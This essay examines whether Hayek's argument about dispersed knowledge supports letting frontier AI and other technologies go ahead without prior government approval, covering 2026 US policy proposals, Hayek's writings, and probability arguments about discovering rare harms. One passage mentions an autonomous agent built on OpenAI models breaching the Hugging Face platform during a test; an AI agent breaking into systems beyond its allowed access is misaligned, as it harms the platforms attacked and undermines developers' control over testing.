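# Decentralised experimentation and the limits of central foresight about technological risk

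## What the argument claims

Decentralised experimentation means many actors trying different things on their own judgement, without a common plan or prior approval. Its defenders in technology policy claim that people who try a new technology in many places, and correct their mistakes as they go, learn more about its dangers than a central authority could foresee. They conclude that governments should let new technologies go ahead and deal with harms as they appear. The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about the planning of whole economies. Today it comes up most often in disputes over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build.

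### Approval before release

In 2026 American politicians argued over whether a developer should need the government's approval before releasing such a model. The worry was chiefly about cyberattacks, after the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order under which models would come out only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). (The FDA is the agency that must approve medicines before anyone may sell them in the United States.)

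President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much milder. He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

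Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, replied the same day. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he granted that the Mythos episode had shown responsible developers cooperating with the government, but he did not trust that to remain the norm and said sharing "shouldn't be optional". In November he and a Republican colleague introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have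 to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it if the government missed its deadline.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, takes the opposite view. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) accepts that the cyber risks are real but thinks approval is the wrong answer to them. Several proposals fall in between. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, Anthropic has quietly offered legislators a draft bill that would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A federal judge would have to order the suspension. Representative Ted Lieu would not restrict release but would let the Department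 of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, as Broadband Breakfast describes in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The voluntary arrangement may not be very voluntary, since Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system.

### The four premises

Opponents of approval have many reasons, and one of them is an argument about what anybody can know. In full it runs as follows.

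1. Dispersion: what one must know to judge a technology's risks lies scattered among many people, and part of it is tacit.
2. Discovery: much of the rest does not exist until people use the technology, and many independent trials find more of it than one trial does.
3. Comparison: a central authority foresees less than the many separate actors find out, and it corrects itself more slowly.
4. Recovery: people can survive, notice and correct the errors they make on the way.

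Conclusion: permission should be the default. Anyone may try a new technology unless there is a specific reason to stop them.

The knowledge problem is Hayek's claim that a central authority cannot gather the dispersed knowledge its decisions would need. Dispersed knowledge is knowledge that many people hold in fragments, with no one holding the whole. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words or data. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an AI model skilled at hacking endangers hospitals. The answer depends partly on which hospitals still run old machines that nobody dares to update. That knowledge is spread among a few thousand technicians, some of whom could not explain how they keep the machines going.

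The difficulty is worse under the Discovery premise, because no questionnaire can collect a fact that nobody yet knows. Hayek called a process that brings out such facts a "discovery procedure", and he thought competition was one. The Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, applies this idea to AI in its summary of an essay by an author named Depp, saying that many of the most important consequences of technological change are "unknowable until they occur". This covers only half of the premise. The argument also needs a thousand separate users to find these consequences sooner than one careful pilot project would, and that does not follow even if consequences appear only in use.

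Comparison probably matters most to the argument. Dispersion and Discovery describe everyone's ignorance, including the developer's, and if nobody can foresee anything, there is no reason to prefer one ignorant party to another. The defender therefore has to show that the centre does worse. The evidence is mixed even on the narrow question of testing models. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* accepts that governments have some expertise in evaluating models but says that the private sector has more. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. If he is right, some of the scattered knowledge is classified and held by the government, where developers cannot get it.

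Trial and error is a sensible way to learn about danger only if people can recover from their mistakes and use what they learn. The argument therefore offers no answer to unrecoverable harm, which is harm so large or lasting that those who suffer it cannot use the lesson. The argument also depends on somebody noticing the error and having a reason to correct it. This is doubtful where there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a firm may keep selling a product that hurts only strangers.

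In policy debate, this conclusion is called permissionless innovation, the default that people may try new technologies without prior approval and that harms are dealt with as they appear. The Mercatus Center's *"Permissionless Innovation" & the Grand Tech Policy Clash of Visions to Come* says successful innovation "requires freedom to experiment and develop". The default is usually contrasted with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Under a default of permission, victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still charge people who misuse a technology. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting those who use AI to break into computers. Lieu's shutdown power would also operate after the event, although it would give one department a great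 deal of authority. When to intervene and how many people decide are separate questions, and using a single label for both tends to hide that.

### Where it came from

The dispute over socialist planning began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which owned all the factories, machines and raw materials would have no real prices for them, and so no way to tell a good use of them from a wasteful one. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, repeatedly raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. Hayek answered, most famously in an essay of 1945, that the board could never collect the knowledge it would need. Both sides believed in trial and error but disagreed over who should run the trials.

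Many readers think the later history of the Soviet Union settles the argument. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, describes Zelenograd, a town on the edge of Moscow that was meant to be a Soviet Silicon Valley. Officials directed its work from the centre, while inventors in California moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientific talent, and Frey attributes its failure to institutions that were hostile to exploration. The example is good evidence that decentralised experimentation is better at producing new technology, but it is little evidence of whether decentralisation is also better at identifying the dangers of that technology.

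People began applying the argument to technological danger in the 1970s and 1980s, when Western countries argued over nuclear power, pesticides and industrial chemicals. In that period the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky named the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and resilience is the capacity to withstand unforeseen harm, recover from it and learn from it. Wildavsky thought governments relied far too much on anticipation. From the 1990s, American internet policy mostly let firms launch services without asking permission first, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer generalised from that experience in a 2014 book. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his complaint in it about a "precautionary mindset" that lets imagined worst cases guide policy. The argument has also been applied to AI since 2023,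 when licences for large AI models became a live proposal.

### Liberty, capture and growth

Castro's article shows how easily this argument gets mixed with others. He compares AI models to speech and publication, for which the United States has long refused to require approval. He contrasts development cycles of a few months with the five to nine years he says the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review the safety of a new aircraft. He expects officials to delay products for political reasons. He also points out that other countries will go on producing capable models, including open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter. These points may be right, but almost none of them depends on what a regulator can know. Castro also wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier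 models, so that it can evaluate their risks, which he would be unlikely to propose if he believed a central body could learn little about them.

A related argument is that liberty has value in itself. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that building and using AI involves many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects, and warns that an administration with loosely defined powers could punish a company for being "too woke". This objection would apply even to a regulator with perfect foresight, and someone who cares little about software companies' free-speech claims could still accept the argument from knowledge.

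Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the regulator to its own purposes, is a problem of motives. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* invokes the economists' phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance between people who want a restriction on moral grounds and people who stand to profit from it. Honest and well-insulated officials would solve the problem of capture, but they would still face Hayek's knowledge problem.

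The same article's title also predicts that regulation will make people poorer, which is an argument from growth. Someone making that argument can accept that a safety rule works and still object that it makes people poorer. Under the argument from knowledge, an approval system may leave people in more danger by preventing the trials that would have revealed the danger. That is a bolder claim and needs different evidence. Figures on lost output or delayed products cannot establish it; one would need to know which dangers were discovered, when, and by whom.

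*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, Depp's essay for the International Center for Law & Economics, separates the argument about regulators' knowledge from other objections to regulation more carefully than most. It treats worries about innovation, competitiveness and growth as secondary, and rests its case on the claim that neither federal nor state regulators know enough to decide what AI should become. But it immediately adds a second argument, which a reader can accept or reject independently of the first: politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control however much regulators knew.

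### From planning an economy to overseeing a hazard

Hayek was criticising the idea of a board that would direct an entire economy. Reviewing one class of product for a few kinds of danger is a much smaller task, yet, as Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* observes, his critique of planning has for decades "underpinned objections to all kinds of regulation". The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* extends his lesson in a single sentence to any panel of officials and any federal agency. The lesson may well apply that widely, but extending it needs a defence, for at least three reasons.

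A planner has to decide repeatedly what everyone should produce and in what quantity, and so needs to know everyone's circumstances. The NSA's task under Gottheimer's bill is different. It would have to find out whether a particular model could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or build a certain kind of weapon. The NSA might be able to answer that even if Depp is right that no official knows what AI should become.

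The kind of knowledge also differs. Hayek meant local facts that soon go out of date, such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty. A laboratory can measure how well a model finds flaws in software, and a law can require the developer to hand over the results.

The most serious difficulty, to my mind's eye of the dispute, concerns the alternative.

In the planning dispute, Hayek could point to the price system as an alternative to central planning, because prices gather scattered information about scarcity without anyone having to collect it. The price of an AI model reflects what customers will pay for it. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the price doesn't reflect the hospital's loss, because that loss is an externality. Anyone who defends permitting decentralised experimentation therefore has to show that something else (lawsuits, insurance, incident reports,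 the press) gathers information about dangers as prices do about scarcity.

The step still has a fair amount in its favour. A general-purpose model poses many dangers, which depend on what people do with it and on the defences of thousands of organisations. Withholding it also has disadvantages, for instance for defenders who could have used it to find their own weak points, and knowledge of these is as scattered as Hayek supposed. Officials can also misjudge recent events. Lieu introduced his shutdown bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems on offer to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill is still in committee, though, and legislators can amend it.

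The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* accepts that regulation can and does solve market failures. It argues that regulators, who cannot know for sure whether a rule will work, fall back on rough theories that lead them to regulate too little as well as too much. On that account, the knowledge problem is a reason to expect mistakes, but not to presume that they will be mistakes of overregulation or of underregulation. Frey's work on growth may refine this point. He finds that centralised bureaucracies do well at exploiting technologies that others have already worked out, while decentralised systems do better at the frontier. If hazards follow the same pattern, central review would suit dangers that experts can already name and test for, but would do badly with those that nobody has thought of yet.

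## Why Hayek thought planners lack the knowledge they need

When economists work out how a society could best use its resources, they take as "given" what people want, what materials there are, and what producers can make from them. Hayek, in *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), asked to whom these facts are given. An economist knows every fact in his example because he made the example up. People in a real economy each know only some of the facts, are wrong about others, and act on what they believe.

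Hayek used house-building as his illustration in the text he later reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948). Brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of new houses, while future buyers save up for a certain number. If the numbers match, everybody can carry out their plans, barring bad weather or a new invention. Otherwise, somebody will be disappointed whatever the weather. In practice such plans fit together fairly well although nobody directs them, and Hayek complained that economists had assumed this when they should have explained it. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour, which economists had studied from the start.

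### Two kinds of knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central planning. If one mind had all the information about preferences and resources, he says, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But the information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. Proving that the facts would determine the right answer if somebody knew them all therefore does not solve the problem. Hayek accuses the economist Joseph Schumpeter of treating such a proof as a solution, and says that anyone who does so has assumed the problem away.

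Hayek thinks everybody plans, including a grocer who orders next week's bread. The dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan for themselves. Hayek proposes to settle it by asking which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know. A central authority has to gather all the relevant knowledge, while people planning under competition each need just enough extra knowledge to fit their plans to everyone else's. Hayek thinks getting that extra knowledge to each person is much easier, though he doesn't claim this for every kind of knowledge.

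Hayek makes an exception for scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. He admits that a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position to command the best of it. Someone still has to choose the experts, but he is willing to assume that this can be done, because he thinks it is a small part of the wider problem. The exception only slightly weakens his argument about running an economy, but it weakens an argument about technological danger much more, because much of the relevant knowledge comes from laboratories.

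The rest of what people know concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". An estate agent knows which flats are free this week. A merchant knows of spare stock that a factory could draw on if its deliveries stopped, and an arbitrageur knows that the same commodity is selling for less in the next town. None of this follows from a general rule. Hayek thinks practically everyone has some knowledge of this sort that nobody else has, and that society can use it only if its holder makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. (The second possibility leaves some room for an authority that consults people before it acts.)

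Hayek thought local knowledge matters so much because circumstances keep changing. If they didn't, a board could draw up one good plan and follow it for years. He disagreed with advocates of planning, who tended to think that a modern factory more or less runs itself once built. He appeals to the experience of businessmen, who know that two managers with the same equipment can have very different costs, and that a factory stays open because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver.

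A planning board can only use reports in the form of statistics, and to make statistics a clerk has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other respects. Those differences may matter to the decision. For example, a return might show ten thousand tonnes of coal in a district without showing that half of it is the wrong grade for the local furnaces, or that a flooded road cuts off the other half. Hayek concludes that the planner will have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

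### The price of tin

The man on the spot has the opposite problem, because he knows his own surroundings and little else, while almost anything that happens in the world might affect what he ought to do. Hayek argued that the man needs to know only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, not which events caused the change, and that he can learn this from their prices.

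Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Less tin is left for everyone else, so its price rises. A firm that makes food cans responds by switching some of its production to glass jars. That raises demand for glass, so other users of glass cut back and makers of glass substitutes get more orders. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful of them know why.

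Hayek thought it very significant that when tin becomes scarcer, a can-maker doesn't need to know whether a mine closed or a rival industry appeared. The price system requires little knowledge from its users because it leaves out the cause. He compares the users of tin to an engineer who watches a few dials without seeing the machinery behind them. He argues that people move in the right direction without being ordered to, though he doesn't claim that their adjustments are perfect, and he grants that the system works less well as prices become more rigid.

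### Where knowledge of danger fits

The essay does not discuss accidents or poisons. Anyone who uses it to argue against regulating technology has to ask which of Hayek's two kinds of knowledge applies to a given danger, and the answer varies greatly between hazards.

The dose at which a toxic solvent damages the liver is the same everywhere. A laboratory can establish it by experiment and publish it for everyone to use. That makes it scientific knowledge in Hayek's sense, so his concession to chosen experts covers it. If all knowledge of danger were like this, the Dispersion premise would be false. But the risk also depends on exposure, which varies with whether the extractor fan in a particular workshop works and whether the people there still wear their gloves in hot weather.

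An unsafe routine in a factory is much closer to what Hayek had in mind. Suppose the guard on a metal press keeps jamming, so the night shift props it open with a piece of wood. No general rule contains this fact, and the national accident figures lump this press together with all the others, so his objection to statistics applies exactly. The night shift knows about the wood but doesn't decide how fast the press has to run, and the manager who does may never have seen it at night. Hayek's man on the spot both has the knowledge and makes the decision. Inside a firm, the person who knows and the person who decides are often different people, and leaving the matter to the firm doesn't change that.

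Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, finds the same division of knowledge in software companies. One developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion. Another knows that a routine silently discards badly formed records. Whether either fact is harmful depends on who uses the system and for what; the discarded records might be medical ones, for example. The managers and specialists who know about the users don't know what the code does. Telling developers to report anything with ethical implications won't help much, because they would need to know how the system is used to recognise what to report. If a developer does notice a problem, colleagues may discount the warning because they consider ethics outside a programmer's expertise.

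So for Gogoll, passing decisions down to the people nearest the code would not be enough either. The paper's examples are illustrations rather than documented incidents, and although it draws on field studies of development teams, it does not measure how often the problem occurs. The argument is still a problem for defenders of decentralisation. If two people each hold half of a warning and neither recognises their half as part of one, the knowledge is dispersed as Hayek says, but the people on the spot can't use it any more than a planner could.

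Misuse poses a different problem. Some households might use a portable heater to dry their laundry, for example. The designer cannot list everything that people will do with the heater. Each household knows what it does with its own, so the knowledge is local, but no household knows about the others. If one heater in ten thousand catches fire each year for this reason, a shop with 500 customers has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one such fire among them in a year, and the shopkeeper would probably put it down to bad luck. Somebody who collected reports from the whole country would see the pattern. Lumping cases together, which Hayek complained about, is the only way to find the danger here. The reports still need to mention the laundry, because a count of fires alone would be of little use.

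The Dispersion premise is therefore true of exposure, routines and misuse, but mostly false of toxicity. Where it is true, a regulator has good reason to doubt that it can know the local facts in advance, but that doesn't mean anyone else will put them together.

A passage in Hayek's 1937 essay "Economics and Knowledge" bears more directly on danger than anything in his better-known "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argues that people can be relied on to learn whatever they are bound to run into while carrying out their own plans. A builder who has misjudged the price of bricks will soon find out, but he may never discover a fact that doesn't get in his way, even if it would have changed his mind. An economy may therefore be stable only because some people have no chance of learning facts that would lead them to alter their plans. Lead paint illustrates the point, though the example isn't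 Hayek's. A decorator sees at once if the paint fails to cover the wall, but he won't learn from the job that a child may fall ill years later from chewing the windowsill.

### Harm without a price

The can-maker could safely know nothing about mining because the price of tin reflected how scarce it was, but prices don't include the harm from an externality such as a factory's smoke.

In the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek writes that the usefulness of competition and private property depends mainly on owners benefiting from all the useful services of their property and suffering for all the damage it does to others. He says no legal arrangement can bring that about in some fields, such as deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories. In such cases "we must find some substitute" for the price mechanism, and the substitute he discusses is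 direct regulation by authority. Later in the book he adds that competition doesn't adequately solve many of the problems that arise when people live close together in towns.

Hayek also gives legislators the job of preventing fraud and deception, including the "exploitation of ignorance", and he says this work is far from finished. It would presumably cover a manufacturer who hides a known danger from his customers. But he argues that the need for regulation where competition can't work is no reason to suppress competition where it can. The planning he opposes in the book is planning meant to replace competition. I doubt that anyone could reconcile this chapter with quoting him against every rule about hazards.

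The chapter gives regulators only limited support, because Hayek allows an authority to regulate smoke without explaining how it will find out how much smoke is worth tolerating. That depends on what it would cost each factory to burn cleaner coal and how badly the smoke affects each street. These are again facts of time and place, and a regulator does not learn them just because prices failed to convey them. The market and the regulator both lack some of the knowledge they need about smoke, so the choice between them depends on the Comparison premise.

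Suppose danger did have a price, for instance because courts made owners pay damages and insurers raised their premiums in response. The owner of a metal press would learn from his premium that the press was dangerous, but not that its guard was jamming. A user of tin can respond correctly to a higher price without knowing why it rose, but the owner of a dangerous machine mostly needs to know the cause of the danger, because otherwise he can only use the machine less.

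The economist Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that people with local knowledge may have no incentive to report it truthfully when a central authority, such as a regulator, asks for it. A factory manager who expects a higher target if he admits to spare capacity, for example, will be tempted to keep quiet about it. This problem is separate from Hayek's, because it applies even to facts that a manager could easily put in a letter, whereas tacit knowledge would not reach the regulator even if everybody were honest. Inspections and penalties for false reports may reduce dishonesty, but they don't make tacit knowledge any easier to report.

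The market for tin largely avoids the problem of dishonesty, because a buyer who exaggerates his need has to pay for the extra tin. Nobody has to back a statement about danger with money, and a firm that has discovered that its product hurts people often has the strongest reason to say nothing. This makes it harder for a regulator to rely on firms' reports, and just as hard to expect that firms, if left alone, will tell their customers and one another what they learn about danger.

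### Can computers gather what planners could not?

Hayek's case depended partly on how much people could write down and how much a board could take in. Computers have increased both. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI able to do all the cognitive work humans do would increase them so much that central control would often become more efficient than decentralised control. They are writing mainly about firms.

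Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. No contract can cover everything that may happen, so it matters who owns the shops and ovens. Ownership determines what each party could still earn if the others walked away, which affects how much effort each puts in beforehand, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties share the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each one what it adds, on average, to the groups it might join.

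Two numbers decide the result. The first, λ (lambda), is the factor by which joint control of both shops multiplies the value of extra effort. The second, α (alpha), is the share of that value, for a single shop, that a manager could obtain alone, without headquarters; it runs from 0 to 1. If headquarters owns everything, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6. If the manager owns her shop, it is proportional to 1/6 + α/2. Multiply both by six, and central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

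λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive under central ownership, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is one half, the condition requires coordination to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5. Central ownership can also produce more in total when the condition fails.

Hayek's argument enters the model as two assumptions: a manager's local knowledge can't leave her head, and her shop is worthless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning her shop if she doesn't cooperate. The advantage from λ disappears, and total output is higher when the managers own their shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this result as a formal version of Hayek's intuition.

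AI changes the result in two ways. The first is codification, which turns tacit or local knowledge into records that a firm can copy and send. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that learn from sensor data, or that extract the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the shop, the earlier condition applies again. Central ownership still wins only if λ is large enough.

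The second channel is processing capacity. Suppose there are N shops and headquarters can deal with only K of them at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, an α of one half and a headquarters that can handle 20 of the cafés, λ has to exceed about 7.6. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

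Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to give out samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today. The authors warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. Much of this happened before modern machine learning, and chains may grow for other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing. But the examples show that a good part of what Hayek expected to stay with the shopkeeper has moved to head office.

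The implications for danger are harder to judge, because the model maximises what the managers and headquarters produce together and leaves out the harm to a neighbour who breathes the fumes from the ovens. A headquarters that sees everything may have no more reason than a local manager to care about the fumes or tell anyone about them. Codification could still help a regulator, because a law can make a firm hand over a database, including its records of faults and near misses, but not unwritten know-how. To that extent, the first channel weakens the Dispersion premise for hazards as well as for cafés, provided that somebody has recorded the right things.

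Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit some exceptions. Machine learning does well on common situations but can fail on the "long tail" of rare ones, for which there is little or no data. Their example is radiology, where experienced doctors know the unusual cases and where the mistakes that matter most for safety occur. They expect the human advantage to shrink as systems get better at learning from a few examples. That may well happen, but serious accidents are mostly rare events, so for now this exception covers a far larger share of questions about danger than of questions about running a café.

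In a 2023 Project Syndicate essay on AI-enabled communism, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued that planning by AI poses only a superficial challenge to Hayek. One of his reasons concerns power. Acemoglu says Stalin had enough information about the Ukrainian harvest in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as he could while millions starved. That is a strong reason to fear a well-informed planner, but like regulatory capture, it is a problem of motives rather than knowledge.

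Acemoglu's other reason is about knowledge. He quotes Hayek's remark that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and infers that not even an all-powerful language model could cope with it. This seems too quick, because Hayek's complaint was that statistics lump unlike things together, and a computer that stores every sale with its time and place doesn't have to do that. Acemoglu is more convincing when he says that Hayek cared as much about how information is created as about how it is used. No database lists the fires that will start when people dry laundry on a heater that isn't yet on sale, and better sensors and more processing power can't record those fires before they happen.

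Acemoglu also thinks AI may undermine the decentralisation that Hayek took for granted. A few large companies lead the technology, and much of humanity could easily end up getting its information from the same model. He concludes that keeping knowledge decentralised may require regulation. Hayek's own essay gives this worry some support. It describes planning by organised industries, "in other words, monopoly", as a halfway house that few people like when they see it. Keeping the government out of a market doesn't ensure that many independent people will make the decisions in it.

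The best answer to the claim that computation removes the planners' knowledge problem is that the missing knowledge is not yet in anyone's data, but Hayek's 1945 essay gives this answer only modest support. Hayek asks there which system makes fuller use of existing knowledge, and in his tin example, users respond to a shortage that somebody already knows about. Near the end, he does mention a process by which people constantly acquire knowledge as well as communicate it, and he made that the main theme of a 1968 lecture. The answer also does not show that many people are needed to create the knowledge, since a single government laboratory could create some by testing what happens when wet laundry is left over a heater.

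## How many separate trials find what nobody foresaw

Hayek's 1968 lecture in Kiel, which Marcellus Snow translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), is about knowledge that nobody has yet. Hayek argues that holding a race, an examination or a poetry prize would be absurd if the organisers knew the winner in advance, and that the same is true of markets. In his view, competition is worth having only where its results are unpredictable and differ from anything people could have deliberately aimed at. If economists really knew all the facts that their textbooks treat as data, he argues, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them.

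Competition necessarily disappoints some people. A baker who opens a shop in the wrong street learns of his mistake by losing money, and other bakers learn by watching him. Hayek adds that most people change their habits only after a few have tried something new and made it necessary for the rest to copy them. If the majority can stop the few from experimenting, nobody learns what the experiments would have shown.

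Hayek concludes from this that the theory of competition can be tested only in artificial cases where the answer doesn't matter. To measure how well competition leads to discoveries, an observer would need a list of everything there was to discover, and anyone who had that list would have no use for competition. He says people can check only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that don't, and he thinks the history of civilisation emphatically shows that they do. The same is true of science, he says, because people trust its methods only for their past results.

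Defenders of the Discovery premise should be careful with this conclusion, because if nobody can measure how well many separate trials reveal what there is to find, they can't either. Fortunately for them, dangers are easier to check than business opportunities. An idle lorry is an opportunity only while it stands idle, and nobody checks years later who missed it. A poisonous solvent stays poisonous, so people can eventually find out what everyone had missed and for how long. Hayek draws the same contrast in the lecture, between the passing circumstances that competition uncovers and the lasting facts that science looks for.

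Statisticians can estimate how many faults nobody has found yet. Suppose two teams inspect the same machine without talking to each other. The first finds 20 faults, and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team caught half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams notice the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones. With only one team there would be no estimate, which is a good reason to add a second team but little reason to add many more.

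### Predicting patterns

Hayek thought that a theory of the market could predict what kind of order would emerge but not particular events. He called predictions of this kind "pattern predictions" and explained them more fully in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He used the scientist Warren Weaver's term "organised complexity" for systems whose behaviour depends on how their many parts connect as well as on what the parts are like. Predicting a particular event in such a system would require knowing the state of every part, which usually nobody can find out.

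Hayek's example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's alertness and the state of their heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect those facts, but a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one the players are playing and what sort of moves to expect. Hayek admits that such predictions are a "second best" beside those of physics, but insists that they can still turn out false and so have scientific content.

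Whether pattern predictions are enough for overseeing a technology depends on what the overseer has to decide. They aren't needed in some systems whose parts don't interact much, where Hayek accepts that frequencies can replace detailed knowledge. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down next year but can estimate how many will. Banks interact more, so they are closer to organised complexity. A regulator who sees that many banks hold the same kind of mortgage debt can predict that a fall in house prices will push them all to sell at once, without knowing which bank will fail or when. That prediction is enough to justify making them all keep larger reserves.

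A pattern prediction is much less help to an official who must decide whether one new product may go on sale, because he needs to know what that product will do once thousands of people have it. He can still test it for dangers he can name, such as a ladder breaking under a heavy user. Pattern predictions are therefore a better basis for general precautions, such as fire exits or the power to recall a product, than for judging each product's social effects in advance. This fits Hayek's advice at the end of his Nobel lecture that people who want to improve society should act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, and not like craftsmen, who shape each piece.

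The claim that many separate trials will reveal a technology's dangers is itself only a pattern prediction. It doesn't predict which danger will be found, or how many people will be hurt before then. A legislator who is told that the market will find the problems can reasonably ask what evidence would show that it had failed to.

### Ten designs and ten copies

In a 1973 essay on liberalism, quoted in the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek says that steady improvement requires "a great many different ways of doing things". They have to be different because variety raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose ten firms each try a different design, and each design has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 89 per cent. If all ten firms build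 the same design, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of a success stays at 20 per cent.

Counting firms can therefore be misleading. Suppose the ten designs all depend on one component from the same supplier, which has a 25 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each design works with a probability of 80 per cent. Each design still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 25 per cent, so the ten firms together learn hardly more than a single firm would.

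The figure would still be 89 per cent if one company or government laboratory paid for all ten designs. The case for separate owners is that a single boss tends to choose all ten on the same hunch and cancel the ones that look silly. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how organisations behave, and the arithmetic doesn't prove it.

The same calculation applies to hidden dangers. If ten independent designs each have a 5 per cent chance of concealing a serious danger, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. With ten copies of one design, the chance is only 5 per cent, but any danger is present in all ten. The expected number of dangerous products is one half in both cases. Variety therefore makes it more likely that some product is dangerous, but much less likely that all of them are. People using a faulty design can then switch to another, provided they survive and find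 out what happened.

### A harm too rare for one firm to see

The second calculation concerns how many uses it takes to notice a problem. Suppose a product injures its user once in every 10,000 uses, and its maker tests it 3,000 times before putting it on sale. The chance that the injury turns up at least once in the test is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26 per cent.

So the maker will probably see no injuries, however honest and careful it is, yet a million uses of the product will cause about 100. This is the best argument for the Discovery premise, because only more uses, and no amount of intelligence at headquarters, would have raised the 26 per cent chance of seeing an injury.

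But suppose 100 firms sell the product and each accounts for 10,000 of the million uses. Each firm would average one injury, but by chance about 37 would see none, 37 exactly one, and 26 two or more. A firm with one injury will probably blame bad luck.

The pattern is even harder to see if ordinary carelessness causes the same injury. Suppose carelessness causes it once in 10,000 uses, so that the defect doubles the rate. A typical firm would see two injuries instead of one, but about a quarter of firms would see two or more even if their products had no defect. Someone with all 100 firms' reports would count 200 injuries instead of the normal 100. Chance alone would rarely push the total above 120, so the defect would be obvious.

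The million uses therefore reveal the danger only if someone pools the reports. Insurers, hospitals, trade associations and journalists all do some of this, so it doesn't require a government, and incident reporting systems exist for the purpose. But pooling is still a central task, whoever does it, and the Discovery premise is false for rare harms in an industry where nobody does it.

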